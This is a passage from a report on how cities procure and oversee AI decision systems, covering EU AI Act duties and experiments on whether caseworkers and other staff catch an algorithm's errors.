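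In the meantime, Rotterdam selected people for these checks at random and worked on a replacement. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) describes a model that was easier to understand and trained only on randomly selected cases. This would have removed one source of bias that remained in Smart Check, because earlier suspicions wouldn't have influenced who was in the training data. Investigators also didn't know whether a person had been selected by the model or at random, so a high score couldn't affect their judgment.

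Rotterdam abandoned the replacement too, because it couldn't rule out bias. Random selection gives every recipient the same chance of a check but finds fewer problems per investigation than even a moderately good model. Cities that buy a model may find this comparison harder than Amsterdam or Rotterdam did. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes purchased algorithms as a blind spot for Dutch municipalities.

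## The EU AI Act: which oversight duties fall on the vendor and which on the city

Most US cities have to negotiate for the right to override a system or see its test results. The EU AI Act will give EU cities much of this by law when they buy high-risk systems, and will also impose duties on them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main oversight duties don't apply until December 2027.

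High-risk systems include AI for eight sensitive areas, such as essential services, employment and law enforcement, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

### Provider and deployer

The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, includes both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. When a city buys a finished product, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer.

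A city is still the deployer even if the software runs on the vendor's computers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that authority over a system means responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, which doesn't necessarily require technical control. A city also remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. Caseworkers who follow the city's instructions are not separate deployers. The guidelines aren't binding and concern the Act's transparency rules, but the Act uses the same definition of deployer throughout.

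A city is both provider and deployer if it builds its own system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, or if it has a consulting firm build a model and launches it under the city's name.

### What the vendor must supply

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use. Among other things, these have to cover:

- the system's purpose and its foreseeable risks;
- the accuracy the vendor found in testing, the measure it used and the conditions that could change the result;
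- the measures for human oversight;
- changes the vendor has already planned, and maintenance such as software updates;
- where relevant, how the city can collect and read the system's logs.

Vendors can leave such questions blank on the GovAI Coalition's voluntary FactSheet, but they must answer them in these instructions. However, the vendor has to provide some of the most useful information, on the training data and the system's performance for particular groups, only "when appropriate". A vendor could cite that condition to omit error rates by group from a welfare system's instructions, though the argument would be weak. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum, so a city still has to judge whether 85% is good enough.

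Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The vendor can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the city to carry out, or do both. For example, a benefits system could block a rejection from being recorded until the caseworker has opened the applicant's file, or the vendor could instruct the city to have a second caseworker check every rejection. The second approach shifts most of the cost to the city, so the city should read the oversight instructions before it signs the contract.

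In either case, the system must enable the city's overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system safely.

The article doesn't require any of the four levels of autonomy on San José's form. A high-risk system with no human intervention would clearly violate the article. Automatic operation with occasional retrospective review would probably violate it too, because the overseers could seldom intervene in individual cases.

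For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than Detroit's two-examiner rule, but a large exception allows EU or national law to waive the requirement for police, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

### What the city must do

The city's main duties are in Article 26. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires a deployer of a high-risk system to:

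- use the system according to the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and inform the vendor of problems where relevant;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them.

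A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems and may not use it if it isn't.

Article 26 requires a city to give its overseers the necessary authority and support. If managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment offices, the city would have trouble arguing that its overseers had that authority.

The city must inform the vendor and the national authority and suspend use of the system if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the vendor. Serious incidents include violations of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a benefits system could qualify.

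Two of these duties can leave gaps in oversight. The city monitors the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions, which may cover technical faults but not the comparison of rejections across groups. The city would then have to add that comparison itself. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for an annual review.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment describes how and how often the city will use the system, who it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The assessment resembles San José's impact assessment form, but the Act also requires public bodies to send the results to the national authority.

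The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before the city starts using the system, and the article doesn't require the city to consult the people affected. A city could therefore comply without consulting a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Vendors and cities must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, considering what employees already know and whom the system affects. The duty also covers contractors who operate a system for the city.

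### When a city becomes the provider

A city can also take on the vendor's duties for a system it bought. Under Article 25, this happens in three situations:

1. **The city puts its own name on a high-risk system.** For instance, it relabels a purchased eligibility system as its own. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** Retraining an eligibility model on local records could qualify if the vendor's original assessment didn't foresee the change and it affects the system's compliance with the Act.
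3. **It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.** An example is using a general chatbot, bought for drafting letters, to assess who qualifies for rent assistance.

The city then needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Few cities could do this without the original vendor's help. Under the 2026 amendments, that help includes, where relevant, sufficient documentation, information about known failures, and technical access for testing.

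The original vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A department that starts using a chatbot to assess applicants despite such a clause would take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the vendor's documents. A city should therefore review new uses of software it already owns as well as new purchases.

### What changed in 2026 and what applies now

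The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duties | Apply from | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | In force, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
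| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas (Articles 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | Not yet in force |

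The last row could matter most to cities. If a vendor first sells a welfare system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the vendor and its city customers have until August 2030 to comply. If it first sells the system in January 2028, the duties apply immediately. The deadline depends on when the vendor first sold the system to anyone, not on when a particular city bought it. A city that buys an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 may therefore get none of the Act's protections for another year. The city should ask when the product first went on sale and write the missing duties into the contract.

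The amendments also weakened the literacy duty. Vendors and cities no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must only support its development, and don't have to "guarantee any specific level". The European Parliament and Council justified this mainly by the burden on small companies, which is a poor reason to relax the duty for a large city. The requirement for competent, trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but doesn't apply until December 2027.

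The amendment also makes retrospective review easier by allowing cities that use AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary, other data wouldn't work and they meet strict security and deletion rules. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. A city can now check a purchased model for ethnic bias without waiting for the vendor, though the amendment doesn't require it to.

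### A purchased welfare system

Suppose a city buys software that scores applications for housing benefits, and the vendor first puts it on the market in January 2028. The system is high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list the evaluation of eligibility for essential public benefits among the high-risk uses. The system is still high-risk if a caseworker makes the final decision. As Addleshaw Goddard explain, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them.

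Before launch, the vendor tests and documents the system and supplies the instructions. The city completes its fundamental rights assessment, sends it to the national authority and chooses the caseworkers who will oversee the scores. It trains them, gives them enough time to read the files and tells applicants that it uses the system.

Four months later, a caseworker reviewing a sample of rejections finds that the system treats irregular earnings as missing information and wrongly recommends rejecting self-employed applicants. The city has reason to think this endangers their rights, so it suspends the system and informs the vendor and the authority. Caseworkers assess applications by hand in the meantime. The vendor must investigate the cause with the city. If the system violates the Act, the vendor must also correct or withdraw it and inform its other customers. One city's review can therefore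 protect applicants elsewhere, which Article 26 alone wouldn't achieve.

### A 311 translation tool

A tool that translates residents' messages about potholes and missed trash collections normally falls outside the eight high-risk areas. Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 therefore don't apply. Article 4 does, so the city must help its call center agents understand AI, for example by explaining that a fluent translation can still be wrong. Data protection law also applies to the residents' personal information.

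The transparency rules add few duties for translation tools. Providers of chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, but the European Commission says this duty does not cover automated translation tools. Vendors must also mark AI-generated text so that software can recognize it. According to *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, an article by the law firm William Fry, translation is exempt from this duty too, but AI-generated summaries are not. If the city adds a chatbot that answers residents or a feature that summarizes their messages, it should check the rules again.

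A city in the EU could count as the provider if it trained a translation model further, as San José did, and launched the result under its own name. That would make little practical difference if the tool only translated, but it would matter if the tool began generating replies.

| Duty | Welfare system: vendor | Welfare system: city | 311 translation: vendor | 311 translation: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
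| Instructions | Write them, including tested accuracy | Follow them | None | None |
| Human oversight | Build in controls or specify what the city must do | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | None | None |
| Monitoring | Track performance after the sale and correct faults | Monitor use, report risks and suspend the system if necessary | None | None |
| Logs | Keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep those it controls for at least six months | None | None |
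| Assessment before use | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | None | None |
| Informing people | Describe the system to the city | Tell applicants that it uses the system | None for translation alone | None for private messages |
| AI literacy | Support its staff | Support its staff | Support its staff | Support its staff |

The columns for translation show how much the Act leaves to the city. A mistranslation that deprives a resident of a service is just as harmful when the tool isn't high-risk, so European cities would be wise to review samples of their translations anyway.

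### Does the Act assume too much of overseers?

The main criticism of these rules is that they require capable overseers without evidence that people can do the job. Article 26 requires "necessary competence" but doesn't define it or set a test for it. A city could give an experienced caseworker a day of training and the authority to override every score, and she might still miss most of the errors. Abbasi and colleagues warn that if buyers don't specify how people and the system interact, the system may in effect make the decisions while staff passively confirm them.

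The Act doesn't rely on human overseers alone. Vendors must achieve appropriate accuracy, test the system before, during and after development, and monitor it once customers use it. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the vendor has met the other requirements. If the vendor has removed most errors and designed a clear screen, the caseworker's task is more manageable.

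The Act does not leave everything to the caseworker, but it remains doubtful whether she can do her part. Articles 14, 15, 17 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Suppose the system scores 10,000 applications and gets 95% right, leaving 500 errors. If caseworkers catch 80% of them, 100 wrong scores get through; if they catch 30%, 350 do. The vendor must declare the system's accuracy, but the city could meet its own duties without ever learning how many errors its caseworkers miss.

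A city can close this gap by including known errors in its acceptance test. For the benefits software, it could give caseworkers 100 old applications, 20 of them with wrong scores, and require the vendor to improve the screen if caseworkers miss too many of the errors.

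## Staff training and whether staff catch a system's errors

If caseworkers miss too many known errors in a test, the city can both train them and ask the vendor for a better screen. Training is the more familiar remedy. Baltimore County retrained its school administrators after the Kenwood incident, Detroit must now teach its officers about face searches, and the EU AI Act requires cities to support their staff's AI literacy. These measures are based on the assumption that training makes people better at overseeing a system. Researchers have run several good experiments on whether people catch errors but have paid much less attention to whether training helps.

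### What training can teach

An employee who oversees an AI system needs three kinds of knowledge. For a call center agent who reads machine translations of 311 messages, they would be:

- **How to operate the tool.** The agent can find the translation and open the original message.
- **How the tool fails.** The agent knows that fluent English can still be wrong, and that misspelled words and terms such as "fire hydrant" have caused trouble before.
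- **When and how to overrule or report it.** The agent knows when to bring in a Vietnamese-speaking colleague, how to correct the record, and who can have the model changed.

People can have one kind without the others. The Kenwood principal knew how to open the alert and enlarge the video, but she contacted a police officer without knowing that the safety office had already cancelled the alert.

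Documents work best for rules and contact details. Under the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), anyone who uses generative AI for city work must check the output against several sources and is responsible for its accuracy. They should be more cautious with riskier uses. This advice is sound, but reading it gives employees no practice in recognizing wrong answers. Documents also go out of date. The city asks staff to reread the guidelines every quarter because the guidance changes, yet the April 2025 version still listed 2021 as the possible cutoff for ChatGPT's information.

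A subject-matter expert can answer questions and explain real mistakes from the service, which may be what happens in the Zoom session for San José's AutoML users. But the staff are watching someone else find the error, so they may understand the explanation and still miss a similar mistake later.

When employees practice on known errors, they get a mix of right and wrong outputs, decide what to do with each one, and then learn which decisions were mistaken. The exercise also gives the city a count of missed errors, which a document or lecture can't provide.

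| | Operating the tool | How it fails | When to overrule or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Steps to look up later | General warnings | The rule and whom to contact |
| Session with an expert | A demonstration | Real examples, with an explanation | Discussion of borderline cases |
| Practice on known errors | Some repetition | Experience of finding errors, and a count of those missed | Rehearsal of the decision, with feedback |

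Practice takes more preparation because somebody has to collect the errors and confirm the right answers. Retrospective review is the natural source of these errors. If a bilingual reviewer finds six bad translations in this month's sample, the city has six exercises for next month's training. Without such reviews, the trainer depends on the vendor to identify errors, and most vendors disclosed little about how they had tested their systems. Kuehnert and colleagues also cite an older study of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own algorithms.

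If a fifth of the outputs in a training exercise are wrong, staff will watch for errors, but they may relax at work, where perhaps one output in a hundred is wrong. A city should therefore also plant occasional errors in ordinary work, in a way that can't affect residents, to see whether staff still catch them.

### Courses, attendance and hours saved

San José runs one of the best-known AI courses for city staff. It launched the AI Upskilling Program with San José State University in September 2024, according to the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *San José Announces Graduation of AI Upskilling Program Cohort* (2025). The program consists of self-paced online modules and a 10-week course. Staff learn responsible AI practices, how to write good chatbot instructions, and how to build their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *A ‘bottom-up’ and ‘in-house’ approach to AI workforce training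 gains traction* (2026).

The program is voluntary. More than 1,000 employees, about 15% of the workforce, have completed it, according to the news site StateScoop. That total covers the whole program, not just the 10-week course. The city wants 30% of its workforce, or about 2,100 of its 7,000 employees, to take part by June 2027.

The city also says the first two groups of graduates saved 10,000 to 20,000 staff hours and $50,000 in consulting costs. Albert Gehami, the city's digital privacy officer, estimated the hours from participating departments' reports of productivity gains of up to 20%, according to StateScoop.

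The estimate is possible but hard to check. Someone who works 2,080 hours a year and becomes 20% more productive saves about 416 hours. The city would need 24 to 48 such people to save 10,000 to 20,000 hours in a year. But 20% was the highest gain departments reported, so the typical gain was presumably smaller and the city would need more people. The city could make a stronger estimate by timing the same tasks with and without AI and including the time staff spend checking the output.

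Hours saved, however accurately measured, do not show whether staff catch a system's errors, because an employee who stops checking drafts also saves time. In slides for an April 2025 session, the City of San José's *AI Upskilling Program* (2025) presented a tool, credited to an IT analyst, that analyzes 311 reports filed under "other issues". The city said the tool saves more than 500 staff hours a year and can quickly identify gaps in services. If the tool regularly misread one type of complaint, the city could save those hours and still overlook a gap. To judge the tool, the city would also need to know how many reports it misreads.

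An employee who creates a chatbot for colleagues does part of what a vendor normally does, including writing its instructions and testing it. This helps oversight because the employee can often fix a fault the same day. But people who build a tool tend to test it with questions they have already thought of. In October 2025, the city planned to buy a platform on which trained employees could create their own assistants. It would be sensible for a colleague from the department that will use each assistant to try to make it fail before launch.

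The city wrote the course itself. Stephen Caines, the chief innovation officer, told Route Fifty that employees can be more open about what they are learning when the course isn't tied to a commercial product. Employees who feel free to admit confusion may also be quicker to report a mistake. The city could test this by comparing the number of error reports from graduates and other employees, although graduates may report more errors because they use AI more.

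Texas House Bill 3512, passed in 2025, requires AI training for state and local government staff, but not all cities could comply immediately. In February 2026, Fort Worth was waiting for the Texas Department of Information Resources to certify at least five training programs, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026).

Certified courses will make attendance easier to verify, but they can't cover the faults of one city's translation tool. A city that can choose between programs should prefer one with realistic exercises and add examples from its own systems.

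Fort Worth's auditors surveyed 27 departments, of which 18 used AI, five didn't, and four didn't reply. Seventeen of the 18 used ChatGPT, often for job descriptions and letters, but some departments used AI for more serious work, such as transcribing and translating 911 calls or deciding which streets to repair first. The auditors found no violations of city policy and concluded that staff checked AI output for accuracy. In some cases, they saw evidence that a supervisor had checked it too.

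This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the auditors relied on interviews, documents and demonstrations. An employee showing an auditor how to use ChatGPT will naturally take care to check the answer. The audit has no count of errors that staff caught or missed. The auditors could have given each employee a draft with three factual mistakes and counted how many the employee found.

Auditors found that Fort Worth employees could still access the city's 2023 AI policy in February 2026, although the city had replaced it in December 2025. The new policy includes training requirements, but it isn't part of the personnel rules that employees must formally accept. The city's mandatory security training already covered AI. That training is a good place to teach employees not to paste confidential records into a chatbot, but it isn't an obvious place to teach a 911 dispatcher to question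 an AI translation. The auditors recommended that the city make AI training mandatory once the state had certified the programs.

It is also unclear how often training should be repeated. San Diego requires a person to check whatever AI does, according to Axios' *How San Diego is using AI*. Ebrahim Tarshizi, who directs an AI program at the University of San Diego, told the outlet that one workshop isn't enough and suggested continuous online courses or monthly meetings. Training this often makes sense for systems that change several times a year, but a monthly meeting about new features would mostly teach staff to operate the tool rather than to catch its errors.

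### When people reject a system's advice

Experiments show more clearly what people do when a system's advice conflicts with other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance.

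The researchers made the scores and written evaluations conflict, so that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. They told a random half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The researchers counted how many participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

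| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants followed the written evaluation instead. The small differences between the algorithm and the consultants in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. In the third, the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. The researchers therefore found no automation bias, which they defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert when other evidence contradicts both.

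These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the participants caught errors, because nobody knew which teacher would perform worst. If the score was as accurate as the researchers claimed, many participants may have been wrong to reject it. The task was also easier than most oversight because the conflicting evidence was beside the score, whereas a dispatcher who sees only a pothole's ranking has to look for the photo.

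The participants also made just one decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that studies in aviation and health care have found automation bias among people who routinely use reliable systems. They expect that public employees could defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how a dispatcher would treat the pothole rankings on the first day than after months of use.

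*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is an older study, but valuable because it examined real decisions. It looked at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers could look up hundreds of pieces of data about a family, too many to use systematically, so the county introduced a tool that reduced them to a single risk score. The county's guidelines strongly encouraged an investigation when the score was among the highest.

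Some of the scores were wrong. The call workers used their experience and other information to send cases for investigation even when the score was low, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). A wrong low score was especially dangerous because it could have left a child at risk without anyone visiting the home.

The call workers had an advantage over many other reviewers because they had heard the caller's account, which was separate from the administrative data behind the score. The Dutch participants also had a separate source, the written evaluation. Such information gives reviewers a reason to doubt a wrong output, as phone records would have done in Robert Williams's case. Training can teach reviewers to look for it, but the city has to make sure they can get it.

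### When people follow wrong advice

The results differ when staff have little besides their own memory to check the system against. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, who had four years of experience on average. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide who gets them.

Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps in California, for which quality control experts had confirmed the correct answers. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the group.

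Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without a chatbot's suggestions, 57% with suggestions from a chatbot that was right 53% to 73% of the time, and 76% with suggestions from one that was right at least 96% of the time. The benefit came from the correct suggestions, but the caseworkers were poor at spotting the wrong ones.

To measure this, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The last column gives a calculation of how often a chatbot would have to be right to help more than it harmed.

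| Questions | Correct answers without a chatbot | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | About 25% | Just over 80% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

For all 35 questions, the break-even point is the value of q at which the average result with the chatbot equals the result without it:

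73% × q + 18.5% × (1 − q) = 38%

This gives a q of about 0.36. The chatbot has to be right far more often on the easy questions, because its errors there can lower caseworkers' accuracy much more. Four questions are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that a chatbot that is right 75% of the time could help staff with unusual cases and still make them worse at routine ones. If most of their questions are routine, the service as a whole could get worse.

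When the chatbot was wrong, caseworkers gave the right answer less than a fifth of the time. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

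The caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right, although they could have got every one right by following it. San José's guidelines recommend "a healthy dose of skepticism", but more skepticism toward every answer would have made these caseworkers less accurate whenever the chatbot was good, so they needed a way to tell which answers to doubt.

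Gosciak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot quote the relevant policy word for word so that staff can check its answer. They were still testing whether this improves accuracy, and any improvement would depend on staff having time to read the quotation. They also suggest that caseworkers might avoid chatbots for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible.

The experiment differs from real work in several ways. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, which probably made wrong suggestions harder to catch. Caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. They also didn't have to write their own questions to the chatbot, and a caseworker's own wording can produce worse answers. The real chatbot that inspired the study was right on 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions but on only 76% when it had to answer in its own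 words. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the study because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

A 14-week trial of that chatbot with caseworkers in Los Angeles is closer to normal conditions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline over time and that successful adoption required continuing support from the organization. It also puts the average improvement in accuracy at 40%. This is presumably a relative figure, since 40% of the control group's 49% is about 20 percentage points, close to the gain in the experiment. The figure doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors caseworkers caught.

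In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report that newer staff gained the most. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, which built the chatbot, while their four co-authors work at universities. The finding is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from a correct answer. They are also likely to have less knowledge that would make them doubt a wrong answer, so they most need practice in spotting errors.

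### Overrides that make a decision worse

Rejecting a system's advice improves a decision only if the advice was wrong. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan-sounding surname for some participants and a typical Dutch surname for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan-sounding surname, and 8.6% did when the teacher had the Dutch one. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

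The evidence for this effect is modest. If the surname made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in 12. Most of the gap came from participants who thought that human consultants had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The researchers found no sign that algorithms make the problem worse, but the experiment is too small to show how well the effect carries over to algorithmic scores.

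Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study that found a similar pattern in real decisions in the US state of Kentucky, where judges had to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, cites later research which found that following the algorithm's recommendations would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe. A high number of overrides in those courts would have been a reason for concern rather than evidence of good oversight.

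The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined the same problem in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had performed well.

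A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and strongly favored men. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers explained this to the participants and warned those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic systems to a similar degree. Even when a system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, but the recommendations still affected the results. Professionals who decided alone favored women. Those who used the fair system did not, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system didn't reduce bias by nationality, because participants also acted on their own preferences.

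The warning alone therefore didn't protect women from the generic system. We can't tell from the study whether it helped a little, because no group used the system without a warning. Most participants also had a financial reason to disregard the warning, because they would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations, including the discriminatory ones. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the professionals had the power and the information to intervene but also had a competing goal.

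This probably happens in real workplaces too. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends training, override guidelines, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

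A city could provide that feedback through retrospective review. If a supervisor reviewed 50 housing benefit decisions a month, each caseworker could learn which of their overrides were right and which of the system's errors they had missed. The supervisor could also check whether a caseworker overrides the system more often for some groups than for others.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

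Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that people often can't do what the policies ask of them, and that training can't remove automation bias. He also found that the policies even so make it easier to justify using a faulty system, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. The vendor and the agency can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

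The FactSheet vendor relied on mandatory human review to manage bias. If reviewers miss a biased result, the vendor can blame the city's staff, and the city can blame the employee who approved it.

Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a city that promises caseworkers will check every score from a benefits system would have to show that they can.

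His claim about people's abilities is too broad if it means that staff can't correct errors at all. The call workers in Allegheny County corrected some, and he acknowledges that study as contrary evidence. Most of the Dutch participants rejected a score that contradicted a written evaluation. But the caseworkers in Los Angeles missed most of the wrong suggestions, and the recruiters and bankers adopted some of a system's bias despite a warning. Whether people can correct a system's errors seems to depend heavily on what other information they have, what they know and what their employer rewards.

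Green is right that human oversight can give false reassurance when nobody checks whether staff catch a system's errors, even if they sometimes do. San José's published forms don't include a count of the errors that staff catch, and the EU AI Act doesn't require one. Staff in Allegheny County have caught errors, but another city can't assume that its staff will do equally well with a different system.

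His solution has drawbacks, however. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and 73% with a chatbot that was right 80% to 93% of the time. They were bad at catching its errors, but their clients would still have received better answers on average. A city that kept such a chatbot out of use until staff could reliably catch its mistakes might leave residents with worse advice. Institutions can also approve things without understanding them, and a small town can't run a large study for every purchase.

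A city should demand stronger evidence that staff catch a system's errors when those errors could do more harm. An occasional check is enough for a tool that drafts newsletters. If a system affects benefits or arrests, the city should test its own staff with known errors before launch and publish the result. It should also compare staff using the system with staff working alone, because people who miss errors may still do better with the system.

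### Does training help people catch errors?

None of these experiments compared trained reviewers with untrained ones, so they don't measure the effect of training itself. They do contain some clues.

Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants who received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm were more likely to recognize the bias than those who received none. This supports teaching staff how a system fails, but recognizing that an algorithm is biased is easier than identifying which of its recommendations are wrong as a result.

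The researchers happened to run the Dutch study of civil servants just after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. These civil servants followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants' score, and they were less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go than the Dutch one. Among participants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance.

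Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal taught civil servants to be alert to discrimination, at least for a while. They acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since a panel linked to the government had invited them. There is no comparable survey of civil servants from before the scandal. Even if the scandal did teach participants something, they may have learned to distrust algorithms in general rather than to recognize a wrong score.

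Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can make people reject accurate advice as well as inaccurate advice. A course that consists mainly of stories about AI failures could have the same effect.

Any test of training therefore has to count both the wrong outputs that staff catch and the right ones that they overturn. Suppose three caseworkers each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

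| | Accepts everything | Overrides half of everything | Overrides selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 50 | 14 |

The second and third caseworkers catch the same number of errors, so a city that counted only the errors caught would rate them equally. But the second makes far more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone.

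San José is well placed to test whether training helps staff catch errors, because more employees want to join its course over time and the city can't teach them all at once. It could train a randomly chosen half of the next volunteers now and the other half three months later, and give everyone the same exercise in between. The exercise might contain 50 outputs from a system they use, ten of them wrong. If untrained staff catch 30% of the errors and training raises this to 50%, about 20 people in each half should usually be enough to detect the difference, as long as individuals' results don't vary too widely.

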